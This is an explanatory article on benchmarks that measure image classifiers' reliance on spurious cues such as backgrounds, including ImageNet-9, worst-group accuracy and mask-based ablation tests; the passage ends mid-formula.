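# Benchmarks for Spurious Cues in Image Classifiers

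## What a spurious cue is and how a test can expose one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as cow, camel or bobcat. Developers build one by feeding a neural network many labelled photographs and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Nothing in that procedure specifies which part of the picture the network should use. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does, and a network that responds to grass will label most cows correctly. Researchers call the grass a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label true. They have built test datasets, or benchmarks, to find out how much classifiers depend on such cues.

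### Cows, camera traps and camels

The standard example of a spurious cue comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running three photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. It did much worse on two pictures of cows by the sea. Its top five tags for one concerned the water, the beach and the absence of people, and for the other the closest it came to "cow" was "mammal". Three photographs can only illustrate the problem, and the experimenters had no control over ClarifAI's training data.

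Beery and colleagues measured performance on other animals, using 57,868 camera-trap images of 15 animal classes from 20 sites in the American Southwest. A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix at one spot in the wild and that heat or motion triggers, so the scenery hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers trained a standard network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same sites and on pictures from nine sites not used in training.

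With empty frames left out, the network mislabelled 19.06% of the images at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, but each site has its own mix, so a network that can recognise a site by its rocks and bushes can make a decent guess at the animal.

A second experiment suggests that background does not explain the whole gap. Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, and trained again. Errors fell sharply, to 8.14% at the familiar sites and 19.56% at the new ones, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Adding more pictures from the same sites barely helped (accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them). The experiment shows that a score at familiar sites overstates performance elsewhere.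 It does not show how much of the difference comes from background, because a crop keeps a rim of scenery, and lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

Staying within one region kept the species constant. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) studied entirely new regions in a follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, and attributed the loss of accuracy to both changed backgrounds and unfamiliar species. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the 2018 pictures with savanna images from the Serengeti to test classifiers across continents.

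The camel example comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns from cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, then fails on cows on sandy beaches. Retellings have merged it with the 2018 work by Beery and colleagues. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell camels from cows, which they did not do.

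### The working vocabulary

Many of the benchmarks start from ImageNet, the photograph collection used in a recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes.

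A core feature is a part or property of the object itself that makes the class label true. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which used paid annotators to sort visual features into core and spurious, gives a dog's limbs as an example. Flowers next to an insect are spurious because they often appear with the insect but are not part of it. Context means everything in an image other than the labelled object, including scenery, other objects and people. Most of the spurious cues that benchmarks examine are context, though a cue can also be something like the object's position in the frame.

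Developers ordinarily train by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the network settings θ with the smallest average error over the n training images:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for the network's prediction on image xᵢ, whose true label is yᵢ. ERM minimizes the average penalty. If 96 of every 100 cows stand on grass, a network that predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass is penalized on only four of them, so ERM only weakly favors a network that has learned to recognize the animal.

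Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some kinds of images. To measure this, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) divides the images into groups that share both a class label and a cue. Two animals and two backgrounds, for example, make four groups, one of which is cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. A classifier that gets 99% of cows on grass and 40% of cows on sand has a worst-group accuracy of at most 40%, however rare cows on sand may be.

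### Who decides that a cue is spurious

In statistics the word has a fairly settled sense. A correlation is spurious when it arises by coincidence or from some third factor, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) puts it. Machine-learning researchers seldom hold to that. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12 of them. The rest gave other grounds for objecting to a correlation, often more than one at a time:

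- it does not hold on new data (44% of papers)
- it is irrelevant to the task (36%)
- it does harm, for instance by reproducing a stereotype (28%)
- a human would not use it (18%)

A cue can be spurious on some of these grounds but not on others. Grass fails on relevance as a cue for cows because it is not part of a cow. Whether the correlation holds on new data depends on where the classifier is used, and on an Alpine dairy farm it may hold all summer. It is hard to argue that relying on grass does harm when the classifier is labeling holiday pictures. People also use scenery to recognize things, so grass may not be spurious by the standard of what a human would use.

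Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer or user intended, and is rarely a property of the data. One of their examples is an ImageNet picture of an angler holding up his catch, labeled "tench", a freshwater fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the label list includes tench but not angler. If it had listed angler instead, the pixels showing the man would have been core features. They also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the strict statistical sense and still be useful. Bright nights and large tides occur together because the moon causes both, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do quite well.

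Context seems to help people recognize objects too, so the phrase "a human would not use it" oversimplifies the evidence on human vision. *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (2018) reports that people who saw small objects for a limited time named 51.4% of them correctly with minimal surroundings and 68.5% with the full scene. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) treats context as an aid to recognition in both people and machines, and tests what happens when objects float in mid-air or appear at the wrong size. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people cope better than machines when context is missing.

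Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, merged ImageNet's classes into 127 and gave volunteers and AlexNet, an influential early network, either the object alone or the background with the object blacked out. The volunteers chose the right class more often from the object alone (81.25% against the network's 75.32%), but the network did better from the background alone (41.65% against 18.36%). The AlexNet tested on backgrounds had trained only on blacked-out pictures, so its score doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on backgrounds. On the full list of 1,000 classes, such a network scored 14.41% on backgrounds, whereas an AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored 3.83%. Backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the label, but an ordinary network may use only some of it, or may be unable to use it once a black rectangle covers the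 object.

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) criticize the literature for calling frequent pairings of object and background spurious and harmful, because context is sometimes needed to identify the object. Their examples include a dog that can be identified only by its owners' presence in the picture, and a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden. Context can also mislead, as in their example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. In their experiments, classifiers that saw only the object were more accurate on unusual backgrounds but less accurate on ordinary ones.

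A benchmark can measure a model's reliance on a cue, meaning how much its prediction changes when someone changes the cue and leaves the object alone. The benchmark cannot settle whether that reliance is a fault, because the answer depends on where the model will be used. Its makers have to assume an answer before they start. Even the definition of a core feature carries such an assumption. *Salient ImageNet* defines the term formally but calls its definition incomplete because it leaves out other possible confounding factors.

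### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the problem

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random share of the photographs, which they set aside before training. Random division makes the training and test sets alike, including in their correlations. If 96% of the cows in training stand on grass, so do about 96% of the cows in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues note that shuffling discards information about how the data changes from one source to the next, which would separate a stable pattern from a spurious one. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) observe in *Noise or Signal* that a model can raise its test score with any correlation that carries over to the test set.

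In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules work on pictures with the original arrangement: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more of these pictures, however many, would not reveal which rule the network used.

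As an invented example, suppose a test set has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels, and 96% of each show the animal on its usual terrain. A classifier that relies heavily on the background might score as follows.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 of 480 correct | 8 of 20 correct |
| Camel | 9 of 20 correct | 475 of 480 correct |

The classifier gets 967 of the 1,000 images right, an average accuracy of 96.7%. Its worst group is cows on sand, where it gets 8 of 20 right, so its worst-group accuracy is 40%. A second classifier relies on the animal and is right 95% of the time in every group, so its average and worst-group accuracy are both 95%. Ranking the two by average accuracy puts the first ahead. Even a rule that ignores the animal and labels every grass image "cow" and every sand image "camel" beats the second classifier on average, with 960 images right, although its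 worst-group accuracy is zero.

The average depends on how the groups are weighted. If all four groups counted equally, the first classifier's average would drop to about 70.7%. Papers in this field often weight each group by its share of the training data instead, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does, which keeps the average high and hides the problem.

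Gaps of this size occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which nearly all the blond people are women. The 162,770 training images include 1,387 of blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. Someone has to think of the cue beforehand and label every test image for it. The worst group is often tiny, and if it has only 20 images of cows on sand, a single image changes the score by five percentage points. A low score also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background, since the cows on sand might be further from the camera. Showing that the sand caused the errors would require comparing images of the same cow on sand and on grass.

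### Testing a model and testing a training method

Benchmarks for spurious cues answer two different questions, and it is easy to quote a result for one as though it answered the other.

One question is how far a given trained model relies on a cue. A hospital might ask this before buying a classifier for chest X-rays. Bell and Wang recount a case in which a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to spot the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, whose position differed between hospitals. The buyer did not choose the training data and may never see it, but needs to know how this particular network behaves when the token moves. Xiao and colleagues ask the same kind of question about networks that others have trained on ImageNet.

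A benchmark can also test whether a training method avoids a spurious cue that is present in its training data. Such a benchmark supplies both the training and test images, and it evaluates mitigation methods, which are training procedures meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark with this use in mind, as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. The baseline is ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which should do badly, since otherwise there is no reliance on the cue to reduce.

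In the hair-colour experiment, for example, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average and needs a group label for every training image. With standard settings, both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, because both networks had fitted the training images almost perfectly and group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, ERM scored 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. Both used the same data, architecture and type of penalty, so most of the difference comes from the method. The experiment did not measure how far any hair classifier already in use relies on gender.

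To expose a spurious cue, a benchmark has to break the correlation between the cue and the label. There are three main ways to do this. The first is to edit images, as ImageNet-9 does by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The second is to sort unedited photographs by context, for example by separating cows on grass from cows on sand. The third is to create the correlation deliberately, as Waterbirds does, by building a training set in which cue and label coincide at a chosen rate and a test set in which they don't coincide at that rate.

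## Swapping backgrounds: ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to measure how much ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of images and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. A dog, for example, might be pasted onto a garden from another dog image or a river from a fish image. If a classifier recognises the dog only in the garden, the change in background caused the error.

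### How the images are made

The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Together they merge 370 of ImageNet's original classes, ranging from 16 for fish to 116 for dog. The nine classes are broad because Xiao and colleagues needed photographs with bounding boxes (rectangles that annotators drew around the object), and ImageNet has too few of those to fill its original classes. Each of the nine has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

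ImageNet-9 can still be used to test a classifier that chooses among 1,000 ImageNet labels. One way to score the classifier is to add up the probabilities it gives to all the dog labels, all the bird labels and so on. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses this method in its audit of 24 off-the-shelf classifiers.

The images come in eight versions. In their names, FG stands for foreground, meaning the object, and BG for background.

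| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Under a black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Under repeated strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
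| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list |

The bounding box was enough for the two versions that hide the object under a rectangle. The others needed the object's outline, which Xiao and colleagues got using GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. Before pasting an object onto a new background, they covered whatever object was already there with copies of a strip from the same picture. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

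They also discarded many photographs, because each had to have exactly one bounding box and GrabCut had to work on it. For the test set, they checked the results by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or included much of the old background, as well as backgrounds that still contained a second animal. The test therefore favours photographs with one object that is easy to separate from the background, and the results may not carry over to cluttered scenes.

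### The background gap

The main metric is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

In both versions, the object is pasted onto a new background, which fits the object's class in Mixed-Same and gives no information about it in Mixed-Rand. The table gives the results for five networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, plus a ResNet-50 (a widely used network) that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes only, using an enlarged training set with about four times as many images. The last column is accuracy on Only-BG-T, where the object is hidden.

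| Network | ImageNet | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |
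| ResNet-50, nine classes | – | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |

For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points. But moving the object to another background of its own class had already lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, from 96.2% to 82.3%. Treating the full 19.9-point drop from Original to Mixed-Rand as the effect of the background would more than triple the figure.

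Mixed-Same controls for the effects of editing. Cutting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. Both pasted versions have these flaws, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel their effect, but only if the flaws do equal harm in both versions. A ragged outline around a dog may matter less against a background typical of dogs than against one typical of fish, in which case some of the gap would come from the editing.

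In Mixed-Same, the background may also not suit the object. It comes from an image of the same class, but the bird class covers 52 kinds of bird, so a seabird can be placed on a forest background. The 13.9 points therefore combine damage from the editing with the effect of unsuitable backgrounds, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

Judged by the gap, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes relies on backgrounds more than twice as much as the other ResNet-50 in the table (14.3 points against 6.0). Yet the two lose almost the same amount of accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, 20.7 and 19.9 points. The second network loses most of it between Original and Mixed-Same, which the gap doesn't count. Perhaps a network that has learned 52 kinds of bird associates different scenery with each kind, so even a background from another bird's photo can mislead it.

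A cleaner control for the editing is to paste each object back onto its own background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this in a similar test with photographs from COCO, another large image collection. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than 8 after this edit, which ruled out six of the 20 classifiers on one set of photographs.

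### Where the gap comes from

Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. One possible explanation for the difference was that telling apart many similar classes forces a network to rely on the object, so they trained networks on the same photographs with 9 to 144 labels. The finest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Varying the amount of training data sixteenfold had no noticeable effect. They left the question open. The loose matching of backgrounds in Mixed-Same might explain part of the difference.

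Networks trained on pictures without the object got 40 to 50% of the Original images right, against 11% for guessing. They had only scenery to learn from, like the AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on pictures with the objects blacked out. The ImageNet-trained networks scored between 12 and 21% on Only-BG-T. Even a background-only picture can contain some information about the object, because the size of the covered patch is related to the object's size.

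Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many images a network can classify only with the background's help. They counted an image if the network got the original right but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. A network trained on the Original version did this on about 35% of the test images. The reverse, where the original background misled the network, happened on only 3%.

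The paper's word "require" is too strong for the 35%. The same kind of network scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the total drop occurred while the background still matched the right class. Some of the 35% must therefore be images that the network would have classified correctly on a random background if the editing had been cleaner.

### Choosing the worst background

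Tests with random backgrounds measure the average effect. To measure the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of the objects.

A network counted as fooled on an object if any of the many backgrounds tested caused an error, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a network would fail in ordinary use. Individual backgrounds were much less effective. The strongest insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and most insect backgrounds fooled it far less often.

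A search like this also produces a different test for every network, so their scores can't be compared. Li looked for combinations that are hard for classifiers in general. The experiment used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, and a "pairing" assigned each kind of object its own background, such as trucks on sea. Li used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, then tested it on classifiers from the other half with new photographs. The 14 classifiers that passed the editing check averaged 50.3% accuracy over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

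Most of that drop came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Among the classifiers Li used for the search, airplanes lost 51.3 points in front of buildings compared with plain grey, but only 4.2 in front of clouds. Dogs lost at most 2.1 points on any background. ImageNet-9's gap averages over such differences, so a classifier with a six-point gap could be nearly unaffected by the background for most classes but fail badly on one.

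### Conflict and removal

In Mixed-Rand images, the object usually suggests one class and the background another. Only-FG removes the background cue without replacing it. A classifier can pass either test and fail the other, so one isn't a stronger version of the other.

Removing a cue shows whether a classifier can do without it, while putting two cues in conflict shows which one the classifier follows. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow or grass. Blacking out the grass doesn't change its answer, because the cow is enough, but it may misclassify a cow standing on sand that suggests a camel. Suppose another classifier uses the background only when the animal is blurred. It will easily pass a conflict test with sharp pictures, but it will fail to recognize blurred animals when the background is removed.

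Whether EfficientNet-b0 or ResNet-50 relies more on backgrounds depends on the test. EfficientNet-b0 classified 11.9% of images correctly from the background alone, which is hardly better than guessing, but its accuracy fell 11.9 points when the background stopped matching the object. ResNet-50 classified 17.8% correctly from the background alone, and its accuracy fell half as much when the background didn't match.

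Comparing the versions can separate the loss of a helpful background from the harm done by a misleading one. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds, 84.1% with black ones and 75.6% with random ones. By this comparison, 5.8 points of the 14.3-point gap between same-class and random backgrounds come from losing the helpful background, and 8.5 come from adding a misleading one. Accuracy fell further, to 71.2%, on Mixed-Next, in which every background belongs to a wrong class.

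The calculation assumes that a black background is neutral, although the network wasn't trained on images of objects on plain black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, finding that across 35 models it made little difference whether objects appeared on black, white or random noise. But a cut-out object looks unnatural on all three, so the comparison can't measure how much the unnatural appearance itself hurts performance. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses both designs on ImageNet-9 to check that its results don't depend on the replacement background. It compares each Mixed-Same image with the same object on a random background, and then with the background removed.

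Research on texture has run into the same problem. In a well-known 2019 experiment, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks depend on texture.

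Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it does not rely on that cue to recognise ordinary pictures. They also found that the texture in the test pictures covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage, and that it brought colour and bits of outline with it. The human volunteers had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

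Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail, and shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed but only 28% after a six-by-six shuffle, which breaks up the shapes of parts. People kept 98% with texture suppressed and 76% after the shuffle. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% after the shuffle, so the standard model's training caused much of its weakness.

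Their experiment doesn't prove the earlier measurement wrong, since a network can prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects without it. Suppression also has faults, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds hard edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Similarly, the black fill in ImageNet-9 removes the background but also adds a black region to the picture.

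### Do better classifiers rely less on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. As ImageNet accuracy increased across the networks they tested, accuracy rose faster on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, which narrowed the gap between the two. The more accurate networks were also better at classifying backgrounds with no object in them, so they had learned more from backgrounds even though they were less easily misled by them.

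The trend is loose. In the first table, the least accurate network has the largest gap, but among the other four, the gap doesn't consistently shrink as accuracy rises. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by 0.4 points in ImageNet accuracy and by almost six points in the gap, and DPN-92, the most accurate, has a larger gap than ResNet-50. A gap also tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, whatever the network has learned.

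*ImageNet-BG* (2025), a newer set with replaced backgrounds, also lowers the accuracy of older networks. With realistic backgrounds, AlexNet fell from 58.1% to 32.7%, VGG 19 from 76.3% to 60.2%, and Inception V3 from 79.0% to 63.7%. These drops are measured against unaltered pictures, so they include the effect of editing itself. Abstract backgrounds already caused most of the drop, and realistic ones lowered accuracy by only another three to five points.

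Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) report these ImageNet-9 results for more recent models in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. DINOv2 is a model that first learns from unlabelled photographs, and iFAM is their own method, built on DINOv2.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 97.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 |
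| DINOv2, base size | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large size | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

Both DINOv2 models are more accurate than ResNet-152 on ordinary images but have larger gaps. The large model is also more accurate than ResNet-152 on random backgrounds, so its larger gap does not make it the worse choice for unusual scenes. Its gap is larger because its lead over ResNet-152 is even greater when the background suits the object.

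iFAM first marks the parts of the image that seem to belong to the object and then classifies using those parts alone. It has the smallest gap of the four and gives up a little accuracy on the originals compared with DINOv2. The benchmark is on firmer ground describing such a model than ranking methods, a job that Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found it does poorly.

The training procedure may matter as much as the design of the network. The ResNet-50 in Aniraj and colleagues' comparison scored 96.4% on Original and 84.6% on Mixed-Rand, whereas Xiao and colleagues' pre-trained ResNet-50 had scored 96.2% and 76.3%. Differences in scoring could account for some of the eight-point gap on Mixed-Rand, but that gap is large for two networks with the same architecture.

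Results also depend on which version serves as the baseline. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests three ways of training a network on images paired with text, each with a simple classifier added and trained on ImageNet-9's original images. From Original to Mixed-Rand, the new method, LeVLJEPA, loses 17.2 points and an established one, SigLIP, loses 18.1. The paper presents the smaller drop as a sign of robustness. But LeVLJEPA also loses less from Original to Mixed-Same, so its background gap, the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, is 11.3 points, very slightly larger than SigLIP's 11.1. These gaps are not comparable with the gaps of 5 or 6 points above, because the added classifiers were trained on the nine-class images.

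The 2020 claim holds up when comparing old, weak networks with better ones, but it's a poor guide for choosing between two good models. The other half of the finding, that networks also get better at using backgrounds, has some recent support. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, all 35 models beat chance on backgrounds alone. BEiT and ConvNeXt, two newer families of networks, scored highest, and older-style convolutional networks scored lower.

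### When the background is worth using

Xiao and colleagues closed the gap by training a network on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are unrelated to the class. The network scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. But it scored only 73.2% on ordinary images, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the originals.

Of the nearly 13 points lost, about 11 seem to come from training on pasted pictures and about two from making the backgrounds random, which trains the network to ignore useful evidence. A network trained on Mixed-Same scored only 75.0% on ordinary images, even though its training backgrounds still predicted the class.

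There is better evidence that backgrounds help. Janouskova and colleagues cite a study by Taesiri and others, who trained one classifier on the objects and another on the backgrounds from part of ImageNet. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. A network that ignores backgrounds loses the chance to use them to classify such images correctly.

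Janouskova and colleagues' own method, Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition (RCOR), tries to keep both kinds of evidence by handling them separately. A detector called OWLv2 first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and gives each box a score w for how object-like its contents are. A classifier then labels each box and the whole picture. Among the boxes, RCOR picks the one with the highest product of w and the classifier's confidence p. It uses that box's label if

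w × p > w₁ × p_F

where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture and p_F is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the whole picture's label.

In one example, the classifier labeled a cropped apple "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, and RCOR returned "apple". In another, it classified a crop of a car as "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture as "car" with 80%, and RCOR returned "car".

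This experiment used ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on two harder sets. ObjectNet has objects in unusual places and positions, and ImageNet-A has natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Model and test | Whole picture | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
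| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt, ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP2, ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

RCOR scored higher than the whole picture in all six rows and higher than the object alone in four. Some of the improvement is unrelated to separating object from context, because combining two predictions usually helps a little, as Janouskova and colleagues point out, and cropping enlarges the object. When they cropped the middle of each ObjectNet picture without a detector, ConvNeXt scored 37.5%, nearly the same as RCOR. On ImageNet-A the same crop reached only 13.8%, so the detector helped there.

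How much the background helps depends on the subject. On FungiTastic, a fungus photograph dataset, a ConvNeXt trained on the objects alone scored 45.0%, against 47.6% for the whole picture and 48.2% for the combination. Fungus species grow in particular habitats, so the forest floor is decent evidence of the species, but the lower score for objects alone may also reflect the detector's greater trouble isolating the fungi.

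On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and test, the whole-picture ConvNeXt scored 37.9%, the object-only version 94.3% and RCOR 83.0%. The combination recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it scored 11 points below the object-only version because it also used the background.

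## Erasing, adding noise and mapping saliency: measurements that use object masks

A segmentation mask marks which pixels of an image belong to the object. Xiao and colleagues used masks to move objects onto new backgrounds, but researchers can also use them to test a classifier without moving the object. They can erase the object or the background and check whether the prediction changes. They can add noise to each region in turn and compare how much performance drops. They can also estimate which pixels mattered most to the prediction and check whether those pixels fall inside the mask. Hard ImageNet later applied all three measurements to fifteen classes with especially strong cues.

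### Erasing the object or the background

Erasing part of an image is called ablation. ImageNet-9 includes images with the object blacked out and images with the background blacked out. With a mask for a smaller part, such as a wheel, a researcher can erase just that part.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset with masks for objects and their parts. It contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including truck, ship, frog and bird. Each class merges two ImageNet classes. The dog class, for example, contains only Labradors and golden retrievers. Paid annotators outlined each object and marked up to 18 attributes, such as wings, horns and floppy ears. The outlines are decent but not exact. On a set of check images, the annotators' attribute masks had an average overlap of 0.745 with the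 reference masks, where 1 is a perfect match.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 21 networks of two main types, ResNets and vision transformers. ResNets are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture, while vision transformers divide the picture into patches and relate every patch to the others. They kept what each network had already learned and trained only a new final layer to choose among the ten classes. Every network then scored above 90% on ordinary test images.

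Transformers did well when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. Accuracy fell furthest for SimCLR, a ResNet trained on unlabelled images, and for ResNets trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to cause errors. Training the final layer on grey-background images fully eliminated the drop in accuracy only for the transformers, so the other networks' features had lost useful information about the object.

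Erasing a single attribute made little difference. The drop was usually below one percentage point, and the largest average drop for any type of network was about 3.5 points. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that attributes people find informative are not very important to classifiers. But a network may use a dog's ears and still recognize the dog when they are erased, because the muzzle and coat remain.

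### What a painted patch adds

A flat patch of any colour, like the black fill in ImageNet-9, may confuse a network that was not trained on such patches. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of ImageNet pictures with black squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Once the squares hid half of each picture, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. They call this effect missingness bias, meaning errors caused by the fill itself rather than by the loss of what it covers.

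The ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. The network changed its answers much less after retraining on pictures with half of the squares blacked out. Since the architecture and the patches were the same, much of the earlier instability must have come from the network's unfamiliarity with blacked-out squares. However, retraining is of limited use for testing the original network because it produces a different one.

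Scattered squares probably disrupt a network more than a single grey background does, so the crossword effect may exaggerate the problem for RIVAL10. Even so, a network may do badly on grey backgrounds either because it relied on the scenery or because the grey itself disrupts it.

The shape of a patch can also reveal the object's class. Blacking out a giraffe along its exact edge leaves a giraffe-shaped hole, so a network that answers "giraffe" might be using the hole rather than the savanna. A rectangle hides the outline but also covers some of the background.

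### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Noise damages a region without deleting it. Moayeri and colleagues made two noisy versions of each image x using its mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

noise on the object: clip(x + n ⊙ m)

noise on the background: clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m))

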